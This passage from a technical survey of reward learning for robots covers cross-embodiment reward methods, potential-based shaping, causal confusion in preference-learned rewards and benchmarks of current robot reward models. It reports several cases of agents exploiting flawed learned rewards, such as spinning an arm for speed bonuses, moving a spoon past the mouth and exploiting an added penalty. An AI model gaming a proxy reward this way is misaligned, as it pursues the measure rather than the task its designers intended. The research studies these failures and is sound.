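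A single comparison also provides little information. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) makes this criticism of yes-or-no preferences and reports that graded comparisons, which also record how strongly a person prefers one option, have worked better. The choice of pairs matters too. Mattson and colleagues sampled their 5,000 labels from all possible pairs of videos. Merge sort, a sorting procedure that chooses each comparison based on earlier ones, can order 600 items with at most 4,977 comparisons. If the judge never erred, 5,000 labels would therefore be enough for a complete ranking, which determines the labels for all 179,700 pairs and supplies every triplet for XTriplets and every bucket for XIRL-Buckets. The number of triplets is so large more because labels were free than because the method needs 128,000 separate judgements.

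### No person gave any of the labels

Every comparison, rating and ranking in the study came from the true reward, so the feedback was always consistent and based on exactly what the final test measured. No real user would give feedback like this. For example, the people who compared Atari videos for T-REX often disagreed with the game score.

Labelling errors would probably affect the two successful methods differently. X-RLHF fits one reward to thousands of labels, so scattered mistakes partly cancel out. In XIRL-Buckets, placing a failed video among successes brings back the alignment problem within that bucket. One misplaced video appears in 31 of the 496 pairs in a bucket of 32, or about 6%, which may do little harm, but several could recreate the original collapse. A person might also disagree with the true reward, for example by preferring a careful delivery to a fast one. The study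 cannot show how much these problems matter, and Mattson and colleagues leave the human side of labelling to future work.

### Poor data from many bodies

The study also does not show whether poor data is more harmful when it comes from several bodies. XIRL worked on good videos of several bodies but collapsed on mixed ones, and Mattson and colleagues did not run it on mixed videos of a single body.

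Abe, Osa and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets*, tested all four combinations in a related setting. Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy from a fixed set of recordings, without further practice. The recordings include actions and rewards, so only the policy has to be learned. They came from 16 simulated walking robots, nine with four legs, six with two and one with six. Each robot had two datasets of a million steps. One was expert walking, and 70% of the other came from the early, clumsy phase of the robot's training. Abe and colleagues trained one policy per robot and one shared policy for all 16, and measured the reward each earned.

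| Robot | Expert data, own policy | Expert data, shared policy | 70% poor data, own policy | 70% poor data, shared policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree G1 (two legs) | 79.1 | 78.8 | 78.9 | 0.9 |
| Unitree H1 (two legs) | 54.1 | 53.4 | 54.5 | 6.0 |
| Unitree Go2 (four legs) | 53.5 | 53.5 | 13.8 | 52.4 |
| Cassie (two legs) | 79.1 | 79.2 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Average of all 16 | 63.3 | 63.4 | 39.4 | 37.6 |

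Neither poor data nor a shared policy alone hurt the G1 or the H1, but the two together left them almost unable to walk. This is negative transfer, in which learning from other robots' data makes a robot perform worse than learning from its own. The Go2 and three other four-legged robots benefited from sharing, probably because most of the data came from similar bodies. Cassie failed on poor data with or without sharing, so poor data alone can also cause failure.

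Abe and colleagues attribute the negative transfer to conflicts between robots, whose data can push the shared network's weights in opposing directions. These conflicts became more frequent as the share of poor data and the variety of robots increased. Among the robots whose reward changed by more than 10 points, those whose directions agreed better with the others' tended to gain more from sharing, with a correlation of 0.82, but there were only six such robots. With a second learning algorithm, TD3+BC, sharing lowered the average reward much more, from 49.7 to 35.6, and no robot gained substantially, so the benefit to the four-legged robots may depend on the algorithm.

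The comparison with reward learning is loose. A walking policy must produce different movements for each body, which makes conflict likely, whereas a reward based on block positions could be the same for all bodies. X-RLHF learned a useful reward from poor attempts by three bodies. But an encoder that partly represents the agent's body could have similar conflicts, and running XIRL on mixed-quality videos of one body would show whether it does.

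Abe and colleagues reduced the damage by grouping robots with similar bodies and updating the shared policy one group at a time. This raised the reward by 34%, averaged over forward and backward walking with 70% poor data. Grouping at random helped by only 3% on forward walking, and grouping mainly by number of legs made results 8% worse, so the measure of similarity has to capture more than leg count. Grouping also increases the number of policy updates. With the same number of updates, the ungrouped method's reward rose from 37.6 to 44.2, compared with 52.0 with grouping, so nearly half of the improvement came from the extra updates.

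## Measurements of the learned rewards

An agent's score shows how well a learned reward works but not why, so Mattson and colleagues also examined the rewards directly. They plotted each reward step by step along one failed and one successful attempt, and measured how accurately each reward ranked the test videos. The plots help explain what the agents did, but ranking accuracy poorly predicted which agents would succeed.

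### Reward curves on a failed and a successful attempt

XIRL trained on successful videos had the most informative curve. On the successful attempt it rises throughout, even while the agent moves away from the zone to fetch more blocks. A hand-written reward for being near the zone would fall then. The gripper and the short stick often make several trips, so their videos show return trips between deliveries, and an encoder trained to match progress across videos probably places them there. An agent practising on this reward gets credit at every stage, which fits its quick delivery of all three blocks. On the failed attempt the curve stays low and almost flat.

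The X-RLHF curve resembles the true reward, jumping when a block lands in the zone and staying flat in between. The flat stretches may explain only part of why agents trained on it relied on a single push, because the true reward is just as flat and agents trained on that did better. Mattson and colleagues also noticed that the learned reward hardly responds to anything the agent does after two blocks are in. Suppose the agent gets the third block in with 30 steps left. The true reward adds 30 × 1/3 = 10 for that block. If the learned reward is only 0.03 higher per step with the third block in, it adds 0.9, and the agent would lose more than that by knocking another block out of the zone for three steps.

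When XIRL was trained on mixed videos, its learned reward had a surprisingly dense curve on the successful attempt, but the curve for the failed attempt spiked upward at the end. A plot of only the successful attempt would have made the reward look good. Mattson and colleagues think the spike suggests that alignment placed failed endings close to successful ones, which would explain why the agents trained on this reward failed so completely.

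XTriplets gave fairly high rewards to states in the failed attempt where the agent was making no progress, so an agent could collect a lot of reward by idling. Mattson and colleagues also write that every reward except the one XIRL learned from mixed videos stayed low and nearly constant on this attempt, which is hard to reconcile with XTriplets giving fairly high rewards. The curves cover only one attempt of each kind, so they suggest explanations for the agents' behaviour but can't confirm them.

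### Why labels on whole attempts leave the shape open

The XIRL and X-RLHF curves differ partly because X-RLHF learns from preference labels through the Bradley–Terry model, which compares the total rewards of two attempts regardless of when each reward arrives.

Two rewards can fit a preference label equally well but differ in how easily an agent learns from them. For example, a person might compare a ten-step attempt that finishes the task with an attempt that receives no reward. One candidate reward gives 0.1 at each of the ten steps, and another gives 1 at the last step. The finished attempt totals 1 under both, so both predict a 73% chance that the person prefers it. If an untrained agent picks the right move half the time and one wrong move ends the attempt, half of its attempts receive some reward under the first candidate. Only one in 1,024 does under the second, and the agent has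 nothing to learn from until its first success.

Comparing a half-finished attempt with an untouched task can help distinguish the two candidates. The half-finished attempt totals 0.5 under the first and 0 under the second, so a label ranking it higher is evidence for the first. Mixed-quality videos contain many such pairs. But the labels for X-RLHF came from a true reward that stays at zero until a block lands, so they contained no preference for approaching a block.

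Labels on totals can also miss the value of the last block. Suppose that in 60 steps, attempt A delivers blocks at steps 20, 30 and 40, and attempt B delivers two at steps 20 and 45. The true totals are 30 and 18.3. A faulty reward that stops rising after two blocks gives 23.3 and 18.3, so A still ranks first because it delivered its second block sooner. Such a reward could match most labels and still give an agent no reason to fetch the third block.

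Judging short clips would fix the shape more closely, but T-REX's clips only inherit the ranks of whole recordings.

Knowing every attempt's total reward exactly would still not fully determine the reward function. According to *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), two rewards give all possible attempts the same totals, up to one shared constant, exactly when they differ by a form of potential shaping or on moves that can never happen. People also may not judge attempts by their totals. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), rewards fitted to human preferences with the sum-of-rewards model often failed to train near-optimal behaviour. The paper suggests this happened because the data lacked certain informative pairs of clips.

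### Potential-based shaping

Potential shaping comes from a 1999 paper by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell, who asked when extra rewards can guide a learner without changing what it should learn. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, uses a bicycle example to illustrate the problem. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for every move forward. A move forward now gives 2 and a move back gives −1, so each round trip gains 1, and the best plan is to circle forever. In a 1998 experiment with a simulated bicycle, the agent drove in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it was rewarded for driving towards the goal and not penalised for driving away.

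Ng, Harada and Russell's remedy is to give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and to pay the agent for changes in it. The bonus for moving from s to s′ is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 1 and potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the road, each move forward earns a bonus of 3 and each move back costs 3, so circling gains nothing.

The general proof uses the same cancellation. Over a whole attempt, each state's potential enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. All that remains, as the derivation in *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows, is

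total bonus = γᵀ × Φ(last state) − Φ(first state)

for an attempt of T steps. The agent can't influence its first state, and over a long enough attempt with γ below 1 the other term shrinks to nothing. Every policy's total therefore shifts by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. Skalse and Abate describe the potential as credit assigned to a state, which every policy starting there then loses from its total.

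*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that, contrary to common belief, some steps in a loop can still earn a positive bonus, but looping never raises the discounted total. It also restates the converse of the theorem, that apart from rescaling the reward, only potential-based bonuses on moves preserve the best policy in every possible environment. If attempts can end early, the potential must be zero in the states where they end, or the agent gets a bonus for stopping in a state with high potential. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives this condition from the link between shaping and the learner's starting estimates.

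Adding the change in a potential turns a reward of 1 at the finish of the ten-step task into a reward of 0.1 for every forward move. The potential rises by 0.1 with each completed step and falls to zero at the end, so the last move gets 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. The best policy stays the same, provided that a backward move is penalized by 0.1.

The choice of potential affects the speed of learning. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with potential-based bonuses makes the same updates as one without them whose initial value estimates include the potential. A good potential is therefore a good initial estimate of how much reward lies ahead. In one of the 1999 experiments, on a grid where each move gave a reward of −1 and went as intended 80% of the time, the potential was minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, which is roughly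 minus the number of moves still needed.

### Distance to the goal, paid at every step

XIRL also uses distance to a goal, but its reward depends on the distance itself instead of the change in distance. Let D(s) be the scaled squared distance in the embedding, so that XIRL's reward is −D(s). If −D were a potential, the reward for moving from s to s′ would be D(s) − γD(s′), which is positive when the agent gets closer. With γ = 1, potential-based rewards sum to zero around any loop, so an agent that waits ten steps at D = 0.5 would receive nothing, but XIRL gives it −5. No potential can therefore reproduce XIRL's reward.

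The theorem's guarantee therefore doesn't apply, and the difference can change which behaviour is best. Suppose D is the fraction of blocks still outside the zone. One plan delivers two blocks at step 10 and stops, and another delivers all three at step 30.

| Length of attempt | Total for two blocks at step 10 | Total for three blocks at step 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 steps | −26.7 | −30 |
| 100 steps | −40 | −30 |

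The incomplete plan gets a higher total reward than finishing in the short attempt and a lower one in the long attempt. If the agent instead got a reward for finishing, with −D added as a potential that is zero at the end, finishing would be the better plan at either length. The true reward in the block-pushing world has the same form as XIRL's. It gives the agent the fraction delivered at every step, so it also favours the incomplete plan at 60 steps.

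The larger difference is that shaping adds a bonus to a reward that already defines the task, and XIRL has no such reward. Over a long discounted attempt, rewarding only changes in distance would give every policy the same total, so the agent would have nothing to aim for. XIRL's distance therefore has to define the goal as well as guide the agent towards it. An error in the embedding, such as placing failed endings next to successful ones, makes the goal wrong. If the embedding were used as a potential alongside a true completion reward, the same error might slow learning but would not change which behaviour is best.

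In Google Research's *Robot See, Robot Do*, XIRL's developers call it surprising that such a simple reward works. It works when the distance tracks progress through the whole task, and the curve on the successful attempt suggests that the distance does so after training on good videos.

Some newer methods reward changes between states. In the survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) separate models that score a state from models that estimate whether a move helped or hurt. They consider the second kind a natural fit for reinforcement learning, but note that its outputs must be added up to find total progress and that errors can accumulate. TimeRewarder, which predicts the time between two frames and also uses a true completion signal, comes close to potential-based shaping. Its rewards would cancel around a loop only if the predicted gaps add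 up consistently, which its training encourages but cannot guarantee.

### Ranking accuracy and policy success

Mattson and colleagues measured accuracy by adding up each learned reward over each test video and comparing the order of these totals with the order of the true totals. Each body's 400 videos make 79,800 pairs. *Pairwise accuracy* is the share of pairs that the learned and true totals put in the same order. *Kendall's tau* is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the number of pairs. It is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for no relation and −1 for a complete reversal.

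The table shows the results for the medium stick, which no reward network was trained on, and the average tau for the three bodies in the training videos.

| Reward | Tau, medium stick | Pairwise accuracy, medium stick | Tau, average of training bodies | Agent with the medium stick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-RLHF | 0.80 | 85% | 0.80 | Good, but relies on one push |
| XIRL, successful videos | 0.78 | 84% | 0.76 | Best |
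| XIRL, mixed videos | 0.61 | 75% | 0.61 | Worst |
| Goal classifier | 0.61 | 76% | 0.56 | Poor |
| XIRL-Buckets | 0.52 | 71% | 0.57 | Slightly below X-RLHF |
| XTriplets | 0.44 | 67% | 0.47 | Poor |

The two rewards that ranked the videos most accurately trained the two best agents, though the more accurate of the two trained the second-best. Among the other rewards, higher accuracy did not always mean a better agent. XIRL-Buckets ranked the videos less accurately than the goal classifier and XIRL on mixed videos, but trained a much better agent than either. Mattson and colleagues say the same of XTriplets, but their accounts of its agents conflict, so XIRL-Buckets is the only clear case.

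The rewards ranked videos of the new body about as well as videos of the familiar bodies, so the change of body didn't cause the drop from good to poor agents. The triplet method varied most, with a tau of 0.65 on the long stick and 0.22 on the short stick.

Part of the problem is that videos with no block delivered all tie at a true total of zero, so no learned reward can order them correctly. These ties probably also explain why tau is higher than the accuracy figures alone would imply. An untrained agent delivers no blocks either, so the comparison doesn't cover the situations in which learning starts. Mattson and colleagues found that several methods gave widely different totals to the videos with no deliveries. They think this spread helped XIRL trained on successful videos, which may reward approaching a block, and hurt XIRL trained on mixed videos, which probably rewards bad endings.

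Totals also don't show what happens within an attempt. A reward that spikes at the end of every failure can still rank most videos correctly if successful videos have higher totals, but an agent that learns from the reward step by step will find the spike. Mattson and colleagues similarly note that a reward can get small but critical parts of the task wrong without much effect on the average.

How much such errors matter depends on how the reward is used. A reward that orders three pairs out of four correctly may be adequate for sorting a video collection but useless for training. Lazzati and Metelli account for this in their theory by measuring the harm from uncertainty about the reward as the loss of performance in a given application.

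### Accurate rewards that train bad policies

Tien, He and colleagues (2022; not the Tian and colleagues who developed RAPL) had already shown in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* that a reward can predict preferences almost perfectly and still train a bad policy. Their three simulated tasks were moving a two-jointed arm to a target, feeding a person with a spoon and scratching an itch on a person's arm. As in Mattson and colleagues' study, the attempts came from an expert policy with varying amounts of random noise, and the labels came from the true reward.

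For each task, Tien and colleagues trained a small neural network on 52,326 comparisons to learn a reward. They tested the reward on 1,770 comparisons between new attempts, then trained agents on it for a million steps and averaged the results of three runs.

| Task | Test comparisons predicted correctly | Success, agent trained on learned reward | Success, agent trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
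| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

Poor training of the agents could have caused the failures, so Tien and colleagues also scored the failing and successful agents with the learned reward. The failing agent scored higher in all three tasks, by 45.0 to 3.4 in reaching, which indicates that the problem was the reward rather than the training.

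In the reaching task, the trained agent folded up the arm and spun it very fast. Speed and reward had a weak positive correlation in the training attempts, and the network learned a small bonus per unit of speed. The agent reached speeds not seen in any training attempt, and at those speeds the total bonus exceeded the reward for reaching the target.

In the feeding task, the network learned to reduce the signed gap between spoon and mouth instead of the distance. The signed gap is, for example, +10 cm when the spoon is in front of the face, 0 at the mouth and −10 cm behind the head. The two measures agree as long as the spoon stays in front, as it did in most training attempts. But the signed gap is lower behind the head than at the mouth, so when the robot was free to move anywhere, it moved the spoon past the mouth.

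Tien and colleagues call this *causal confusion*, meaning that the network relies on features that go along with good behaviour in the data without causing the preference. They varied several conditions to see what made it worse:

- Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds greatly improved the reaching agent. It did little for feeding, where the misleading feature was the gap itself, which is relevant.
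- Errors in the preference labels lowered the agents' performance sharply while test accuracy stayed high. With two of the four kinds of simulated error, accuracy was at least as high as with a perfect judge.
- When the feeding reward could not observe the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth and spilled its contents on the way. It succeeded in 4% of attempts, against 97% when the reward could observe everything relevant. An agent that could not observe the food but trained on the true reward succeeded in 99%.
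- More data and larger networks did not solve the scratching task. Adding an input that directly indicated whether a scratch had occurred improved performance greatly.

Tien and colleagues measured the distance between learned and true rewards with EPIC, which ignores differences due only to scale or potential shaping. Rewards learned from noisy labels were closer to the true reward than rewards learned from perfect labels on the states in the training data, but further from it on the states that the trained agents visited. A test on held-out videos resembles the first measurement, but the agent's success depends on how accurate the reward is on the states the agent visits.

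Tien and colleagues tried one way of penalising an agent for straying from the training data, but performance got worse because the agent exploited the penalty too. They conclude that learners should collect new comparisons as the agent reaches new situations, though they explored this only briefly.

### What later studies found

Choosing the comparisons more carefully can help. In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) built six grid-world tasks whose data contain misleading clues. In one, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves. Successful agents stop at the goal, so still water is correlated with success, and the learned reward can be high wherever the water is still, even away from the goal.

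Chen and colleagues' method, IMPEC, asks for judgements that place one attempt at a time in a single ranked list. It picks the attempt whose placement would most reduce its uncertainty about the reward, then derives a label for every pair in the list. With the same number of judgements, agents on a task with lava to avoid earned 17.7 on average, against 8.7 with ordinary preference learning. The ordinary method also varied far more across its five runs because only some learned the wrong goal. IMPEC had the highest average on five of the six tasks, but the statistical evidence is modest. All the methods did badly on the sixth, which involves finding a door that is usually in the same wall during training. The simulated judge made few mistakes, and Chen and colleagues warn that a ranked list may be sensitive to errors.

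Other studies have found that accuracy does predict success, at least among rewards of the same kind. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, trained a model that watches a whole simulated episode and gives one progress score from 1 to 5. They saved versions of the model at several stages of training, measured each version's average error on new episodes, and used each to improve a robot policy. More accurate versions led to better policies on three tasks, with a correlation of 0.83.

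This does not contradict Mattson and colleagues. Every version gave a single score per episode, so the rewards could not differ in shape within an episode. The policies had also learned from demonstrations beforehand, which probably kept them closer to familiar situations than an agent trained from scratch. Including the untrained model widened the range of accuracy, which tends to raise a correlation. Lee and colleagues also found that learned progress scores worked nearly as well as true success signals, while a learned yes-or-no success signal did much worse.

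*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) learns a reward from both comparisons of whole attempts and progress labels. The comparisons rank the attempts but leave open how the reward changes within each one. The progress labels, which rise steadily to 1 over a successful attempt, determine that change. Failed attempts, whose progress is hard to label, need only comparisons. The model sees every video as eight frames, so it can't use length as a sign of quality.

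They tested each component separately on simulated tasks the model had not seen. In the table, *time correlation* measures how steadily the reward rises during successful attempts.

| Training data | Time correlation | Tau | Final reward, success minus failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.11 |
| With comparisons, no real failures | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.22 |
| With comparisons, including failures | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.46 |

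The time correlation was high for all three rewards, including the one that was worst at separating success from failure. This matches Mattson and colleagues' plots, in which XIRL trained on mixed videos looked informative on a successful attempt. Tau was a better guide here. On two tasks, agents learned fastest with the reward with the highest tau, needing a quarter to half as much practice as with a reward for success alone.

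Liang and colleagues calculated tau from the reward at the end of each attempt, whereas Mattson and colleagues used the total reward. XIRL on mixed videos goes wrong at the end of the attempt, so Liang and colleagues' version of tau might have exposed the fault. Their test attempts also usefully included several kinds of failure. In one example, when the robot drops a marker near a pen holder, Robometer's reward falls sharply, while RoboReward's stays high.

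The most recent evidence is similar but more limited. *Grana* (2026) compares reward models by their average error in predicting progress on 50 unfamiliar tasks. Across four sources of reward, lower error went with equal or higher policy success on two further tasks, inserting a star-shaped piece and moving tubes to a rack. The best reward led the runner-up by 65% to 50% on the first and 67% to 42% on the second, but with 20 and 12 trials, each lead amounts to three successes.

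## Tests on real robots and current reward models

Most methods described so far learn a reward for a single task. A general-purpose reward model instead uses one network to score videos of many robots doing many tasks, each against a written instruction such as "open the middle drawer". Developers usually start from a vision–language model, a network already trained on large amounts of images and text, and train it further on robot videos. Those videos mostly show successes, so developers also have to find or create examples of failure.

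### Where the examples of failure come from

The easiest way to label progress in a successful video is by elapsed time, so that frame t of a T-frame video gets a target of t/T. A model can do well on this label by learning only that later frames score higher, regardless of what happens to the objects. Developers therefore add negative examples, which are videos or moments that should score low.

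| Negative example | Reward model | What it teaches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful video played backwards | ReWiND, Robometer | Progress can be undone | Setbacks that look nothing like a reversed success |
| Successful video cut short | RoboReward | An unfinished attempt is worth less | Attempts that run to the end and still fail |
| Successful video with another task's instruction | RoboReward, Robometer | The score depends on the instruction | The right action on the wrong object |
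| Recorded failure compared with a success | Robometer | How real failures differ from successes | The moment when the attempt went wrong |
| Marked retry | ReTVL | Scores should dip at a mistake and recover afterwards | Mistakes that nobody corrected |

ReWiND (2025) trains a small network to predict progress and rewinds successful videos to imitate failure. Robometer also uses rewinding. For example, a clip might run forward to frame 6 of 10 and then back to frame 3, with progress targets that rise to 0.6 and fall to 0.3. Rewound videos, like TimeRewarder's reversed frame pairs, leave out some kinds of failure. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* points out that a real setback, such as a dropped object, unfolds forward in time.

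RoboReward grades a whole attempt from 1 to 5. It makes low-graded training examples from successful videos by cutting them short or swapping their instructions. Every step in a shortened video is still a good one. In a video with a swapped instruction, nearly every step is wrong for the new task, unlike a failure such as putting a cup on the wrong shelf, where only one detail is wrong. The training data also include some real failures from RoboArena, a project in which people at several sites run policies on real robots and score the results without knowing which policy they are running.

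Robometer's training set has over a million videos from 21 kinds of robot, as well as videos of people. The training method requires knowing which attempts failed, but nobody has to compare videos or mark frames. A program pairs a success with a failure at the same task and labels the success as better. It also pairs videos of different tasks, labels the one that matches the instruction as better and gives the other a progress target of zero.

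Mixed-quality demonstrations can also supply their own negative examples. A person steering a robot may miss a block, back off and try again. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (Qin, Lu et al., 2026) presents ReTVL, which only needs an annotator to mark when each correction begins. It trains the reward model to score frames shortly before and after the mark higher than frames at the mark in the same video, because the attempt was getting worse before the mark and the robot was recovering after it. The loss applies the Bradley–Terry form to single frames and gives less weight to comparisons with frames further from the mark. Away from the retries, successful videos keep the t/T target.

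On four tasks with a real arm, Qin and colleagues trained ReTVL on 30 annotated attempts per task and tested on 20 new ones. ReTVL scored the frames before a mistake above the frames at the mistake 74% of the time, compared with 9% for Robometer. Yet Robometer's scores correlated almost perfectly with time on clean successes (0.994), which again shows that this correlation is a poor test of whether a model detects mistakes. The comparison favours ReTVL because it had trained on these tasks, while Robometer is a general model.

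They then used the scores to weight behavioural cloning. A short sequence of actions counts for more if the score rises more than usual during it, and for nothing if the rise is at least two standard deviations below average. The policies succeeded in 80% of trials, compared with 63% when the weights came from a model trained on the time left until success and 41% for ordinary cloning. Each figure averages 80 trials, so the gain over ordinary cloning is clear. The method helps only where demonstrators notice and repair their mistakes. If every demonstrator circles the target before delivering a block, for example, the demonstrations contain no retry to mark.

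### What recorded failures add

Liang and colleagues measured how much each ingredient of Robometer contributes, using 976 real videos from three institutions. The videos show six robot bodies, three of them absent from the training data. The table gives the agreement with the true ranking of attempts (Kendall's tau) and the average difference in final reward between successes and failures.

| Training | Tau | Success minus failure |
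|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With comparisons, no recorded failures | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With comparisons, including recorded failures | 0.64 | 0.32 |

Recorded failures helped, but comparisons built entirely from successes helped more. In the simulated version of this test, described earlier, recorded failures gave the larger gain. This may be because the simulated failures came from the same family of tasks as the test, while the real test used new robots and scenes.

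Learning from failure data also requires a capable network. Liang and colleagues gave the same million videos to an enlarged version of ReWiND's network, which does not start from a vision–language model, and its tau was 0.01. RoboReward's tau was 0.50. Robometer reached 0.55 when it was trained on RoboReward's data, so most of its advantage over RoboReward came from its own data, which differ from RoboReward's in size and variety as well as in the number of failures.

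The rewards also worked for training on a physical robot. Liang and colleagues started with π0, a policy trained on many tasks, which succeeded in 20% of attempts at a new single-stage task. They left the policy's network unchanged and used reinforcement learning to choose the random noise from which it generates actions. After at most 45 minutes of practice, success rose to 85% with Robometer's reward and 55% with RoboReward's. On a two-stage task, success rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer but did not improve with RoboReward, which often gave the maximum score for picking up the wrong object. Because the reward model also decided when an attempt had succeeded, these scores ended attempts early and reinforced the error. Each success rate comes from 20 trials.

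Robometer was also better at detecting failures. On 100 attempts at seven tasks, 70 of which failed, its average F1 score was 0.81, against 0.74 for RoboReward and 0.33 for the general model GPT-5 mini. F1 combines the share of real cases a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

### The argument for collecting bad behaviour

Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) argue in *Position* that good reward models need recordings of failed, clumsy and even dangerous behaviour. They also examine how well general models agree with people across many tasks. Tian led the earlier work on RAPL, which learned people's preferences from 20 rankings per task on a real robot, but only for one task at a time.

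They used RoboArena's recordings, in which a person has scored each attempt from 0 to 100. For each pair of attempts at the same task, they checked whether the reward model and the person ranked the same attempt higher. They tested three models: ReWiND, which they trained on a large collection of expert demonstrations; GVL, which uses a vision–language model (here GPT-5) to estimate progress; and Robo-Dopamine, a vision–language model with further training on progress labels. On picking and placing, the models matched the human ranking on 72% to 77% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Agreement fell to a little over 60% for turning objects and pouring, and to between 52% and 62% for using tools.

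The models mostly erred by giving rewards that were too high. In a video from the researchers' laboratory, a two-handed robot lifted a lid and knocked a bowl with it, though the instruction said not to touch the bowl. All three models kept raising the reward. In another video, the reward from ReWiND and GVL kept rising while nuts spilled outside the plate.

Part of the disagreement may also arise because Tian and colleagues rank attempts by the sum of the rewards over all frames. A slow attempt can get a larger sum than a quick, better one, so unequal video lengths may lower the agreement even if the frame-by-frame scores are accurate.

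Tian and colleagues tested whether bad examples help by adding some to GVL's prompt without retraining the model. Written descriptions of common failures made little difference. Adding videos of the failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks such as picking and pushing. Accuracy on the hardest tasks improved only when the examples also showed how the reward should change from frame to frame during the failure, and the gain was about 10%. Nobody had labelled those frames, so they had GVL produce ten reward sequences for each pair of attempts and kept one that ranked the pair the same way a person had.

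This is direct evidence that real failures contain information the models lacked, but it does not fully support the claim in the paper's title. The examples came from the same benchmark and tasks as the test, so the gain might not extend to new tasks. The experiment also measured agreement with people and did not train any policy.

Tian and colleagues answer several objections to training reward models on failure data. Vision–language models have seen accidents and failures on the web, but few of these involve robots, and they don't come with a judgement of how bad the behaviour was. Some mistakes may be invisible to cameras and need touch or force sensors, but people judged the behaviour well without them. Estimates of the model's own uncertainty might replace failure data, but without failures to test on, it is hard to know how often a model wrongly approves one. Rules that a computer can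 check would remove the need to learn a reward, but they have been hard to write for open-ended tasks.

The main obstacle is still that every robot failure takes time on a physical machine and may damage it, whereas a language model can generate thousands of bad answers in parallel. The paper therefore recommends that laboratories start by keeping data from the failures that already happen during testing and ordinary operation.

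### The argument for learning from successes alone

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Dream2Reward*, take the opposite position, that successful demonstrations already contain enough to recognise mistakes. A progress score depends on how finished the scene looks, so it can stay high after an object has been knocked out of reach near the goal. Their method scores the change between two moments instead. From recent frames and the instruction, a network trained only on successes predicts how the image embedding would change over the next few steps of a successful attempt. The reward compares this prediction with the change that occurred:

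reward = direction × size − 0.3 × (1 − size)

Direction is the cosine of the angle between the two changes, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Size is the length of the shorter change divided by the length of the longer one.

| What happens | Direction | Size | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The predicted change | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The right direction, half as far | 1 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
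| The right direction, twice as far | 1 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Almost nothing moves | about 0 | about 0 | −0.3 |
| The predicted change in reverse | −1 | 1 | −1 |

A stalled robot therefore loses reward even if it stalls next to the goal. If a robot makes a mistake and then resumes the right motion, the reward can rise again immediately. Zhang and colleagues report that the method separates successes from failures better than progress scores do, reduces reward exploitation, and improves policies on four real tabletop tasks.

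The method needs no catalogue of things that can go wrong, which answers part of the argument for failure data. However, it has to recognise a mistake as a departure from expected motion, and some mistakes depart from it only slightly. Nuts that land beside the plate change the image much less than a dropped cup does. The method also makes a single prediction for each situation, so it may penalise a good attempt that takes a less common route. After a serious mistake, the robot may be in a situation that no demonstration covers, where the prediction is a guess.

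For mixed-quality data, the larger problem is that the training videos must all show successes. If an unsorted collection includes dropped objects, the network learns drops as part of normal motion. Someone therefore still has to separate successes from failures, even though the method then ignores the failures.

### Scoring whole attempts and scoring steps

The November 2026 survey *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* includes a benchmark, RRM-Bench-1K, that tests whether rewards follow what happened to the objects. It has 1,117 videos of real robots running learned policies on 52 tasks, including failures that occurred naturally. Annotators marked when each part of a task was completed, lost or recovered, and a program converted the marks into a reference score for every moment. The survey tested 27 evaluators: 19 specialised reward models, seven general vision–language models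 and a model that returns probabilities over fixed answers.

Four sets of videos separate success from the signs that usually accompany it:

- Action and effect: the robot makes the right motion without the result, such as wiping with an empty gripper.
- Constraints: the robot handles an object well but uses the wrong object or puts it in the wrong place.
- Persistence: the robot achieves something and then loses it, as when it shelves a book and then knocks over the shelf.
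- Visibility: the camera does not show what decides the outcome.

The evaluators were good at judging whole attempts. Keeping the tenth of attempts with the highest final scores from Robometer would select only complete successes, whereas 47% of a random selection would be complete successes. The evaluators were much worse at recognising setbacks. The reference score fell in 1,702 of the 17,381 one-second steps in which it changed. The table compares the two abilities for some of the evaluators.

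| Evaluator | Complete successes in its top tenth | Falls it detected | Predicted falls that were real | F1 for falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 100% | 26% | 18% | 0.21 |
| RoboReward | 93% | 4% | 21% | 0.07 |
| Flora-Rewarder | 90% | 47% | 17% | 0.25 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, shown the whole video | 87% | 24% | 74% | 0.37 |
| VLAC-8B | 40% | 29% | 12% | 0.17 |

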